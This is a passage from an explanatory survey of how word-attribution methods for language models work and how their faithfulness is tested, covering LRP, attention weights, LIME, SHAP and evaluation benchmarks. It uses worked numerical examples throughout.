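Here *zᵢⱼ* is the contribution of unit *i* to unit *j*, and *zⱼ* is the sum of all contributions to *j*. If a unit with relevance 2 received contributions of 6 and −2, which add up to 4, it passes back 3 and −1. These add up to the unit's own relevance, so the relevance in every layer adds up to the same output score, apart from a portion that goes to constants in the network.

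This works for sums, but a transformer also multiplies attention weights by values, applies softmax, and rescales its lists of numbers in normalisation steps. *Playing the network backward* (2026) explains that this breaks conservation because the attention weights and the rescaling both depend on the input. *XAI for Transformers* restores conservation by treating the attention weights, and the number each normalisation step divides by, as constants, so that all the relevance flows through the values.

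*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) still treats the divisor as a constant, but not the attention weights. When an attention weight multiplies a value, each receives half of the product's relevance. The weight's half continues through softmax to the queries and keys. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", relevance from the pronoun "it" can therefore reach the words that determined where the attention went, as well as the words whose content the attention brought in. Softmax produces equal positive weights even when all its inputs are zero. The method treats this output as a built-in constant that absorbs some of the relevance, so relevance is not strictly conserved at softmax.

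The term 5*nb* in the two-word model is also a product, so it can show what these rules do. The last row of the table uses a rearranged formula that gives the same score for every text.

| Formula | Rule for products | "not" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −*n* − 3*b* + 5*nb* | Equal halves | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| −*n* − 3*b* + 5*nb* | "not" held constant | −1 | 2 |
| −*n*(1 − *b*) − 3*b*(1 − *n*) + *nb* | Equal halves | 0.5 | 0.5 |

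The scores in every row add up to 1, so conservation alone doesn't determine them. Holding "not" constant gives "bad" the entire joint effect. In the rearranged formula, the first two terms are zero for "not bad", and the words share the remaining 1. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both formulas, because it depends only on how the output score varies with the input.

Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a defect of LRP. They argue that two networks that always produce the same outputs should get the same attributions, because training could have produced either one by chance. A reasonable reply is that faithful explanations should differ when networks reach the same output by different steps. But this supports LRP only if its rules follow those steps, and dividing a product into halves is a convention that matches no step in the network. LRP's designers can also miss a step.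 According to *Revisiting LRP*, earlier versions for transformers ignored word order, which violated conservation and lost the relevance that belonged to position.

Arras and colleagues compared the methods on sentences where grammar suggests which word should matter. In "The keys to the cabinet are old", for example, the subject "keys" decides between "is" and "are". When a model had chosen the right verb form, they checked how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. On a small Llama 3.2 model, AttnLRP ranked the subject in the top two 88 per cent of the time, LRP with constant attention weights 69 per cent, gradient times input 37 per cent and the size of the gradient 28 per cent, against 24 per cent for random scores. But on the small version of GPT-2, LRP with constant attention did slightly better than AttnLRP, and the researchers could not explain why. A faithful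 map would also fail this test if the model had used some other clue to choose the right verb form.

### Are attention weights an explanation?

Attention weights can be displayed as a saliency map without further calculation, because the model already computes them and they are positive and sum to 1. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether such maps show which words mattered to the prediction. Across a range of language tasks, they found that the learned weights often had no correlation with gradient-based scores. They also found that they could replace the learned weights in trained models with very different ones and get equivalent predictions. If a classifier gives a review the same label whether most of the weight is on "unfulfilling" or on "suspense", a map of the weights is poor evidence that "unfulfilling" was the reason.

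If two tokens both have the value 3, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same result as weights of 0.1 and 0.9. Values may well be similar in a recurrent network, an older design that processes a text word by word while carrying a running summary. Because of that summary, the numbers for one word already contain information about others.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, worked with recurrent networks and disputed what the replacement weights prove. A network learns its attention together with its other parameters, so changing the attention without retraining the rest can bias the test. They proposed four tests. The first replaces the learned attention with equal weights for all words, to see whether attention matters for the task. The second trains the model several times from different random starting points, to measure how much attention normally varies.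 The third trains whole models to predict reliably with attention unlike the original's. The fourth is a diagnostic that uses frozen weights from trained models. They could train networks with deliberately different attention, but those networks' attention weights performed poorly on the diagnostic. The learned weights therefore seem to hold information about the words that the substitutes lack.

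The two sets of results are compatible. Attention weights are not a faithful explanation by default, but the existence of alternative weights does not show that the learned ones are meaningless. The remaining dispute is largely about what counts as an explanation, and Wiegreffe and Pinter say that whether attention qualifies depends on the definition. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) describes the debate as unlikely to be resolved soon, and Han, Lee and Lee (2025) still describe it as open in *Contrast-CAT*. Even where attention agrees with other measures of importance, it may not help people much. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) restricted their human studies to tasks where the measures agree and still concluded that attention was unsuitable for increasing trust and reliance.

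Attention weights in transformers have two further problems that do not depend on definitions. Achtibat and colleagues note that the weights are not specific to an output, so a map of them is the same whether it is meant to explain a review's high score for "positive" or its low score for "negative". The weights are also never negative, so they cannot show two words pushing a score in opposite directions, as integrated gradients does for "not" and "bad".

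Newer methods often combine attention with other quantities. Contrast-CAT multiplies a token's attention by a gradient and by the difference between the numbers the model computes for the token and those from a reference text that scores close to zero for the label. In the review "It is very slow.", which the classifier labelled negative, it gave "slow" the highest score. An earlier method that used no reference text missed the word.

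### When the output is a long text

A gradient explains one number, which suits a classifier, but a model that writes an answer computes new scores for the whole vocabulary before every token. Madsen and colleagues say the usual solution is to repeat the explanation at each step, but warn that this may not adequately capture how the steps combine.

When a model generates text, each output token has its own set of input scores, so the result is a large table instead of a single map. With a prompt of 300 tokens and an answer of 200, the first output token has 300 inputs to score and the last has 499, because the model's earlier output also counts as input. The table therefore holds 79,900 scores. The earlier output can also hide the influence of the prompt. Suppose a prompt mentions France and the model writes "The capital is Paris, which lies on the Seine". When the model produces "Seine",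 "Paris" may receive much of the score, although "France" led the model to write "Paris". Adding up the scores for "France" over all the steps would then understate its influence.

Whoever makes the map must also choose which number to explain at each step. A token's probability can rise only because the scores of other tokens have fallen. Arras and colleagues explain the difference between two scores before softmax, such as the scores for "are" and "is". This narrows the question to why the model preferred one word to a particular alternative, but for free text someone must first choose that alternative.

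Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, warn that noise can accumulate from step to step and that different methods produce scores on very different scales. Their method, Grad-ELLM, combines gradients with a loosened form of attention for each new token, sets negative contributions to zero, and aggregates the results over the steps. In one long negative review, it highlighted the phrase "very little positive", while other methods tended to pick out "positive" or nearby words separately. They tested it alongside older methods on Llama and Mistral models, using five datasets, two of which required free text. No method was clearly best when they kept mainly the high-scoring words and blanked out the others.

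### Cost and access

Gradient maps and AttnLRP need one forward pass, which computes the output, and one backward pass for each score they explain. Arras and colleagues showed that, with a few changes to the forward pass, ordinary gradient software can compute AttnLRP 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original program. Integrated gradients needs a backward pass for every step along its line. At 50 steps per token, a 200-token answer would need 10,000 backward passes, compared with 200 for a plain gradient. Huang and Chan used only 16 steps to limit memory use, which is fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues recommend.

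All of these methods also need access to the model's internals. Gradients depend on the weights and on the intermediate results of every layer, so researchers can compute them for models with published weights, such as Llama and Mistral. A customer who can only send text to a company's model and read the reply can't compute them.

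## How do LIME and SHAP explain a prediction from inputs and outputs alone?

A customer who can't compute gradients can still change a text, send it to the model again and compare the outputs. LIME and SHAP do this by removing words in many combinations, recording the model's outputs and summarising the results as one score per word. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identified 26 methods that remove parts of the input. The designer of such a method chooses how to remove a word, which output to measure and how to turn the measurements into scores. These three choices are independent, and Covert and colleagues created more than 60 new methods by recombining them.

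### Deleting one word at a time

The simplest method is occlusion, which deletes a single word and records how much the output changes:

occlusion score of a word = *f*(full text) − *f*(text without the word)

In the two-word model, *f* = −*n* − 3*b* + 5*nb*, the text "not bad" scores 1, "bad" scores −3 and "not" scores −1. Occlusion therefore assigns 4 to "not" and 2 to "bad", the same values as the plain gradient. It again counts the joint effect twice.

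Occlusion can also give too little credit. If a review calls a film both "awful" and "terrible", and either word is enough for a negative label, deleting one barely changes the output. Both words then score close to zero, although together they decided the label. Sarpong and Commey point out that occlusion measures a word's effect only when all the other words are present.

### LIME fits a simple model around one text

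LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, deletes several words at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any classifier. It fits a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one near a single text. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe the steps of the standard program for text:

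1. List the distinct words in the text, and call their number *d*.
2. Draw a random number from 1 to *d* and delete that many randomly chosen words, including every repetition of them. Do this 5,000 times.
3. Send each shortened text to the model and record the output, such as the probability of "positive".
4. Give each shortened text a weight that is larger the closer it is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the outputs from which words are present. Its coefficients are the word scores.

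Formally, LIME looks for the surrogate *g* that minimises

Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))² + Ω(*g*)

Here *z* is a shortened text, *z*′ is the same text written as ones and zeros for present and absent words, and π(*z*) is its weight. The sum measures how badly the surrogate imitates the model, giving more weight to nearby texts. Ω(*g*) penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite for any surrogate that uses more than *K* words, so a reader never sees more than *K* scores. Because trying every set of *K* words would take too long, they choose the words with the lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, and then fit the coefficients of the chosen words.

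LIME's best-known example is a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. The held-out posts had the same headers, so relying on these words did not lower the measured accuracy.

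Mardaoui and Garreau analyzed LIME mathematically on models simple enough for the right explanation to be clear. For a linear model, a word's LIME score is approximately its coefficient times its value in the text. For small decision trees, LIME gives large scores to the words that decide the prediction. There is no such guarantee for transformers. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly nonlinear even near the text, there may be no faithful linear surrogate. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the sampled texts and showing users the result.

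### The choice of weights can reverse a score

The two-word model is far from linear. It has only four possible texts, so we can fit the surrogate to all of them without random sampling. With equal weights, the best fit is

*g* = −1.25 + 1.5*n* − 0.5*b*

The scores are 1.5 for "not" and −0.5 for "bad". The surrogate predicts −0.25 for "not bad", but the model's score is +1, so the surrogate gets the sign wrong for the text it is supposed to explain. Its predictions for the other three texts are also off by 1.25 each, because adding up separate word effects can't reproduce a joint effect.

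LIME is meant to favour nearby texts, so suppose that each deletion halves the weight. The full text then has a weight of 1, each one-word text 1/2, and the empty text 1/4. The best fit becomes

*g* = −2.22 + 2.33*n* + 0.33*b*

The word "bad" now counts in the text's favour, although neither the model nor the text has changed. More generally, if each deletion multiplies the weight by *w*, the score for "bad" is 5/(1 + *w*) − 3, which is positive when *w* is below 2/3. As *w* approaches zero, the scores approach occlusion's 4 and 2. The weights set the balance between the effect of "bad" on its own and its effect after "not".

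With real classifiers too, the sign of a word's LIME score can change with a setting called the width. LIME weights each altered text by exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is its distance from the original text and σ is the width, which the user can set. Mardaoui and Garreau plotted the score of the word "came" in one text against the width and found that, in their units, it was negative at about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. The program's default is 0.25, and they know of no principled way to choose the width. They also show that the weight depends only on how many words are missing, so deleting "the" moves a text as far from the original as deleting "unfulfilling".

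Random sampling adds another source of uncertainty, as *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) emphasises. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the scores stabilise as the number of samples increases. But the number of samples their proof requires rises with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, so the proof offers little assurance for a long text.

### SHAP divides the score among the words

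Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, wanted to avoid choosing weights by rule of thumb. Their method, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), uses a formula that Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are the words and the winnings are the model's score. Starting from an empty text, we bring in the words one at a time, note how much each changes the score when it enters, and average over all possible orders of entry:

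| Order of entry | Change from "not" | Change from "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "bad" | −1 | 2 |
| "bad", then "not" | 4 | −3 |
| Average | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The order of entry has nothing to do with the order of words in the sentence. For a text of *M* words, the general formula is

φ*ᵢ* = Σ*_S* [|*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

*S* ranges over every set of words that leaves out word *i*, |*S*| is the number of words in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's score when only those words are present. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the words in *S* enter before word *i*. With two words, the fraction is 1/2 for both possible sets *S*.

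Lundberg and Lee consider explanations that consist of a base value plus one number for each word. They proved that the Shapley formula is the only one that gives such explanations three properties:

- **Local accuracy:** the base value and the word scores add up to the model's output, which is completeness under another name.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the original input gets a score of zero.
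- **Consistency:** if a model changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before in every context, its score does not fall.

Sarpong and Commey outline why Shapley's own conditions, which are similar, allow only one way to divide a score among the words. Any scoring function is a sum of terms, such as −*n*, −3*b* and 5*nb*, each of which counts only when every word in a particular set is present. Words with interchangeable roles in a term must get equal shares of it, and a word's total must be the sum of its shares across terms. For "not bad", this splits the joint effect equally between the two words, as integrated gradients does.

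The theorem is a good reason to prefer SHAP for dividing a total, which occlusion and LIME usually fail to do. But a word's share of the total can differ from the effect of deleting that word. An editor who relied on SHAP's −0.5 for "bad" might cut the word to raise the score, but the score would fall by 2. The theorem also takes *v*(*S*) as given, so it doesn't specify how to present a text with missing words to the model.

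### KernelSHAP avoids trying every combination

Exact SHAP scores require the model's output for every combination of words. The five-word review "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" has 32 combinations, a 20-word text has over a million, and a 300-token prompt has about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible above about 20 features.

One remedy is to average over a random sample of orders. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP instead uses the same kind of regression as LIME, with no complexity penalty and with these weights:

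π(*z*′) = (*M* − 1) / [C(*M*, *k*) × *k* × (*M* − *k*)]

Here *k* is the number of words left in the text and C(*M*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* words out of *M*. For the five-word review, the weights differ greatly from LIME's defaults:

| Words left | LIME weight (default width) | KernelSHAP weight |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | infinite |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.067 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.067 |
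| 1 | 0.09 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0.0003 | infinite |

LIME gives almost no weight to texts with only one word left, while KernelSHAP gives them the same weight as texts with only one word missing. A Shapley value averages a word's effect over every order in which the words can be added, and a word is as likely to be added first as last, so both kinds of text matter. KernelSHAP also gives infinite weight to the empty and the full text, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly on both.

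In the two-word model, KernelSHAP gives each one-word text a weight of 1/2. The surrogate must give 0 for the empty text and 1 for "not bad", and the best fit is *g* = 1.5*n* − 0.5*b*, whose coefficients are the exact SHAP scores. Equal weights gave the same coefficients, but with a base value of −1.25, so the total was wrong. KernelSHAP gets the total right but misses the model's output on each one-word text by 2.5. A surrogate with SHAP scores therefore divides one output among the words, and can be a poor guide to what the model does with other texts.

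The regression gives exact Shapley values only if it includes every combination of input features. In practice, programs use a sample of the combinations. Kancharla's unstable SHAP scores for DistilBERT came from a version of KernelSHAP.

### What does it mean for a word to be absent?

In the two-word model, setting *b* to 0 removes "bad" completely. A real language model has no such variable, so a program has to give it altered text, and different replacements can produce different scores.

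Deletion, the obvious choice, can leave text unlike anything in the model's training data. LIME deletes about half the words in an average sample. Erasing a single token can also distort the result, as Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) showed in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*. Their classifier gave "It's also, clearly, great fun." a 0.979 probability of being positive, which fell to 0.890 when they replaced the second comma with a padding token. The classifier may have been reacting to the strange input rather than to the loss of the comma.

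Kim and colleagues instead replaced each token with likely alternatives from BERT, a transformer trained to fill in hidden words. They averaged the classifier's outputs, weighting each by the probability BERT assigned to that alternative. Neutral words had an average score of 0.053 with this method, compared with 0.175 when the replacement was padding.

Replacing a word instead of deleting it changes the question from how the model would react without the word to how it would react to another word in its place. In a review that called something a "bit" disappointing, "bit" counted against the negative label, because likely alternatives such as "very" would have made the review harsher. Deletion did not reveal this effect.

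Replacement can also understate the importance of a word that is easy to predict from its context. In the two-word example, suppose a fill-in model, given "not" followed by a blank, assigns a probability of 0.8 to "bad" and 0.2 to a neutral word that the sentiment model ignores. The sentiment model's average output with the blank filled in is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, so "bad" gets 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 instead of the 2 it gets from occlusion. If the fill-in model were certain of "bad", the word would get zero.

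Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, found this in practice. In the phrase "a good stepping stone", BERT gave "stepping" a probability of 0.98, and the word's score was close to zero. The score stayed close to zero even after they randomised the classifier's weights, so it could not have reflected what the classifier had learned. They also found that Kim and colleagues' main test favoured replacement because it used BERT to replace words. When they deleted words in the test instead, deletion did better. Four other tests gave no evidence that replacing single words was better than deleting them. Using BERT to fill the many gaps in LIME's samples did improve LIME's results on tests that retrain the classifier without the highest-scoring words, but it did not improve LIME's agreement with human annotations.

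In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared five ways of removing words by measuring how much accuracy classifiers lost when a random 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens were missing. The best methods, which lost the least accuracy, were replacing the missing tokens with BERT's mask token, which marks a hidden word, and blocking attention to them. Averaging over likely replacements was regularly more than 10 percentage points worse than the best method. This may be partly because BERT's guesses deteriorate when too many words are missing, as Kim and colleagues themselves expected.

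Hase and colleagues argue that unnatural inputs are a problem because people expect a word's score to reflect what the model learned from its data. They accept that the score measures a real change in a particular model's output when the word is removed. But they imagine a classifier trained only on single words, where replacing the word with a mask token always gives the same output. No training example contained that token, so the output depends largely on accidents such as the random starting values of the parameters, and these accidents partly determine every word's score. They propose including texts with missing words in the training. This lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 points on six datasets, but it requires control over training, and the explanation then describes the retrained model.

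SHAP's original definition of absence is closer to replacement. It sets *v*(*S*) to the model's average output over all inputs that contain the known words. Lundberg and Lee often simplify this by drawing the missing words independently of the known ones, which can produce nonsense. Without that simplification, SHAP can give scores to words that the model ignores. Suppose a sentiment model ignores "at all" in "not bad at all". Texts with "at all" contain "not" more often than other texts, so knowing that "at all" is present changes the average output, and the phrase gets a score.

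Sarpong and Commey report that researchers disagree about which version to use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend independent replacement for almost all purposes, because the stricter version treats association as causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the stricter version for risk management, because independent replacement tests the model on inputs that never occur. The argument for independent replacement seems stronger when the goal is to find out what a model uses, but only if the model's reaction to unnatural text is informative.

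That condition is doubtful for some chat models. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) tested a version of Google's Gemma trained to follow instructions. The model often treated texts as unlike its normal input when words were masked or erased, or when attention to them was blocked. This problem did not occur when a second model rewrote the words.

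### Explaining a generated answer

When a model writes text, these methods need a number to explain, just as saliency maps do. One option is the probability of the model's original answer. A program alters the prompt, appends that answer, and multiplies the probabilities the model assigns to the answer's tokens. Because the result is a single number, each prompt token gets one score instead of a separate score for every output token. For the prompt that mentions France, this number includes the probability of "Paris" as well as "Seine", so the score for "France" includes its effect on "Paris".

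Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, define a prompt token's score as

*A* = log [P(answer | prompt) / P(answer | prompt with the token unknown)]

If the answer has a probability of 0.2 with the full prompt and 0.05 when one token is unknown, that token's score is log 4, or about 1.39. The lower probability is an average over every token in the vocabulary, each tried in that position and weighted by how well it fits the rest of the prompt. The weights come from the language model itself. Because the model only predicts from left to right, each weight combines the probability of the token after the earlier words with the probability of the later words after that token.

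A negative score means that the answer would on average be more probable with another token in that position. One prompt gave a short text about the Cassini space probe under the heading "Passage" and asked when the probe was launched. A small Llama model gave a muddled answer, and the second half of the word "Passage" had a negative score. Changing the heading to "Sentence", based on the preferred alternative token, produced a more coherent answer.

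Shilpika and colleagues report that their method usually outperformed or came close to five others, including occlusion and LIME. The evidence is thin, since they used only seven prompts and models with fewer than two billion parameters. Their deletion test also replaced tokens instead of deleting them, and Pham and colleagues' results suggest that this may have favoured a method based on replacement. Trying the whole vocabulary for each prompt token takes hours of graphics processor time, though Shilpika and colleagues expect that using only the most likely tokens would reduce this.

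The probability of an exact answer may fall sharply even when its information stays the same. For example, a changed prompt may lead the model to write "It was launched in 1997" instead of "The answer is 1997". Someone interested in the date could instead measure whether the answer contains "1997", but this would miss any other changes in the answer.

Scoring spans, such as phrases or sentences, instead of tokens is also useful for long prompts. A 300-token prompt with 12 sentences has only 4,096 combinations of sentences, few enough to compute exact SHAP scores. Removing a whole sentence is also more likely to leave readable text than removing individual tokens. If we treat "not bad" as one span in the two-word model, its score is 1 and there is no joint effect to divide. However, a span's score doesn't show what each word contributed, and someone has to decide where each span begins and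 ends.

### Which methods work without the weights?

Occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP need only a way to submit altered texts and measure the results. How much they can detect depends on what the interface returns:

| What the user can obtain | What the user can do |
|---|---|
| Only a label or a written reply | Apply all three methods to a yes-or-no target, such as whether the reply contains "1997" |
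| The probability of each label | Apply all three to the probability, which registers smaller effects |
| The probability of each token in a supplied text | Explain a whole answer, including with Shilpika and colleagues' score |
| The weights | Block attention to a word, or use gradients |

Ribeiro and colleagues allow a yes-or-no output, but it is coarse. If deleting a word lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.98 to 0.60, the label stays the same and occlusion gives the word a score of zero. LIME and KernelSHAP may still detect the word's effect, because the label can change when other words are also missing. If a chat system varies its replies at random, the user has to send each altered prompt several times and count how often the target appears.

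Shilpika and colleagues contrast models that run on the user's own computer, where token probabilities are easy to obtain, with chatbots and vendors' interfaces. Replacing words with likely alternatives doesn't require the explained model's probabilities, because a separate model such as BERT can supply the alternatives.

The number of queries matters when a vendor charges for each one. For the five-word review, occlusion needs 6 queries and exact SHAP needs 32, while LIME draws 5,000 samples by default, nearly all of them repeats. Exact SHAP needs fewer queries than LIME's default for any text of up to 12 distinct words. For longer texts, users have to sample combinations or score larger spans.

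## Do word scores reflect what the model computed?

For the text "not bad", the methods described so far give the word "bad" scores such as 2, 0.33 and −0.5. We can trace each number back to the formula of the two-word model, *f* = −*n* − 3*b* + 5*nb*, but a transformer's formula is too long to check this way. If two methods disagree about a word in a film review, we can't tell from the scores whether either method is faithful, so researchers have to test attributions indirectly.

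### Deleting the highest-scoring words

Most automatic tests delete the words that a method ranked highest and run the model again. If those words produced the output, the output should change. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two measures of this kind that are now in wide use:

comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone)

Here *x* is the text, *r* is the set of highest-scoring words, and *m* is the probability of the model's predicted label for the full text. Suppose a classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 for a review, 0.60 after we delete "never", and 0.90 when it receives only "never". The word has a comprehensiveness of 0.35 and a sufficiency of 0.05. High comprehensiveness is good because it means the prediction depended on the highest-scoring words, and low sufficiency is good because it means those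 words alone nearly reproduce the output. To avoid depending on a single cut-off, DeYoung and colleagues repeat the test with the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens and average the results.

They used seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each label. These are the results for film reviews, with a classifier built on BERT:

| Scores from | Agreement with annotators | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
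|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random numbers | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

LIME did best on both measures in six of the seven datasets. On film reviews, attention agreed best with the annotators but was the least faithful of the three methods, as measured by comprehensiveness. On a dataset of sentence pairs, keeping only the words with the most attention preserved less of the model's output than keeping random words.

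LIME may lead partly because it works by deleting words, as the test does. When only one word is deleted, comprehensiveness equals that word's occlusion score, so no method can beat occlusion at picking the word.

Another limit is that the test uses the word scores only to choose which words to delete, so their sizes and signs do not otherwise affect the result. In the two-word model, occlusion, the plain gradient, LIME, integrated gradients and SHAP all rank "not" first in "not bad". Deleting "not" lowers the model's output from 1 to −3, and keeping only "not" lowers it to −1. All five methods therefore get a comprehensiveness of 4 and a sufficiency of 2, although occlusion gives "bad" +2 and SHAP gives it −0.5. The test would distinguish the version of layer-wise relevance propagation that holds "not" constant, because that version ranks "bad" first and gets the worse values of 2 and 4.

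Researchers can retrain the model to keep gaps in the text from distorting the result. In a test by Hooker and colleagues, which DeYoung and colleagues contrast with their own, researchers delete the highest-scoring part of the inputs, train a new model on what remains, and measure how much accuracy drops. The new model has been trained on text with gaps, but the scores were meant to explain the original model. Suppose the original classifier relied on "awful" and ignored "terrible", although the two words usually occur together. If we delete "awful" from every review, a new classifier can learn from "terrible" and be just as accurate. The test would then count against a method that had correctly given "awful" a high score.

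### A test that rewarded keeping more words

Zhao and Shan proposed a softer form of deletion that accounts for the size of each score. It keeps each token with a probability equal to its score and blanks out the embeddings of the rest. A token with a score of 0.9 is therefore kept nine times out of ten.

Huang and Chan showed that keeping each word with a probability equal to its score favours any method whose scores are high overall. Suppose one method gives two words scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and another gives them 0.3 and 0.2. The ranking and the ratio are the same, but both words are kept 54 per cent of the time under the first method and 6 per cent under the second. The larger scores seem to preserve the output better simply because more of the text is left.

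The effect was large enough to make random scores look good. With a Llama model and film reviews, random scores kept 80 tokens on average and got a soft sufficiency of 0.132, where higher is better. Integrated gradients kept 18 tokens and got 0.089. Only Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, beat random scores, keeping 62 tokens and getting 0.138.

Their correction raises all of a method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the tokens. They repeat the comparison for shares from 5 to 95 per cent and average the results. With this correction, every method had better average sufficiency than random scores on both Llama and Mistral.

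The results for comprehensiveness were less encouraging. Grad-ELLM had the highest average on both models, but it scored 0.919 against 0.779 for random scores on one and only 0.520 against 0.499 on the other. Nearly three quarters of the larger gap came from a single dataset of yes-or-no questions. Attention weights and two other methods averaged below random scores on one model, as did gradient times input and the size of the gradient on the other. Huang and Chan also found that methods outperformed random scores only when the target share was above about half. They couldn't tell whether this was because the models need a lot of context to do the task or because the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

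### Randomising the model

A faithful saliency map should at least depend on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. If a map looks the same afterwards, it can't explain anything the network learned.

The plain gradient changed, as it should. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced the same maps however much of the network was randomised. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a photograph without using a trained model. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the signs of the scores lost all relation to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were random, but a person could still make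 out the bird in the maps because both methods multiply by the input image, which contains the bird.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Maps made with integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed the outlines of handwritten digits, and the researchers warn that an analyst could mistake such maps for legitimate explanations.

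*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the weight test on images and found that the maps changed under random weights for every method that leaves the gradients unmodified. It suggests that random weights may also make the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier, so part of the change in a map could be noise. Pham and colleagues applied the same idea to text and found that the score of the word "stepping" hardly changed when they randomised the classifier.

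A method can pass this test and still be wrong. If a program computed the right scores for "not" and "bad" and then swapped them, the swapped scores would still change whenever the model's weights changed.

### Planting a shortcut

Researchers can check word scores against a known answer if they decide in advance what the model will rely on. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) did this by planting shortcuts, simple rules that work on the training data but shouldn't be trusted elsewhere. Real classifiers learn such rules too. For example, when a film review contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", BERT classifiers trained on such reviews largely ignore the rest of the text.

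They took two sets of film reviews and one set of comments labelled as toxic or not, and enlarged each by 20 per cent with altered copies. Each copy contained invented tokens at random positions, and those tokens determined its label. They used three kinds of rule:

- **Single token:** one invented token means positive and another means negative.
- **Token in context:** the same tokens determine the label only if a further invented token is also present.
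- **Ordered pair:** two invented tokens determine the label by the order in which they appear.

The classifiers trained on this data labelled at least 99.7 per cent of new altered texts correctly. Classifiers trained without the altered copies got 50 per cent, the rate expected by chance, so the planted tokens must have determined the labels. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average.

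The test is then whether a method ranks the planted tokens highest. The table gives the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top for short film reviews. The LSTM is a recurrent network.

| Method | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: ordered | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
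| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The simplest method did best on BERT and worst on the LSTM when the rule involved more than one token. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's design, in which each layer adds to its input, makes the gradients less noisy. They also note that in earlier retraining tests on LSTMs, a method's performance depended on the task. They trained each classifier only once, so small differences in the table mean little.

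Details of the set-up mattered as much as the choice of method. The BERT figures above for integrated gradients used the mask token as the baseline. With padding tokens as the baseline, precision rose from 0.71 to 0.79 for the single token but fell from 0.71 to 0.14 for the ordered pair. With all-zero embeddings as the baseline, integrated gradients had the same precision as gradient times input, even with 1,000 steps. For the plain gradient, averaging the signed entries instead of measuring their overall size cut precision on BERT from 0.99 to about 0.4.

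This test avoids the problems of deletion, but it covers only one kind of reason for a prediction. A planted token decides the label every time, whereas ordinary words usually have smaller effects that depend on one another. A map can also highlight the right tokens without revealing the rule. If the label depends on the order of two tokens, highlighting both does not show that their order matters.

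### Training on data with nothing to find

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and ModernBERT, a 2024 successor, to classify sequences of 20 random tokens with random labels, so there was no pattern to learn. One dataset consisted only of full stops and commas. They trained each model ten times and recorded which token each of six methods ranked first in each test sequence. Without bias, each of the 20 positions should rank first about equally often.

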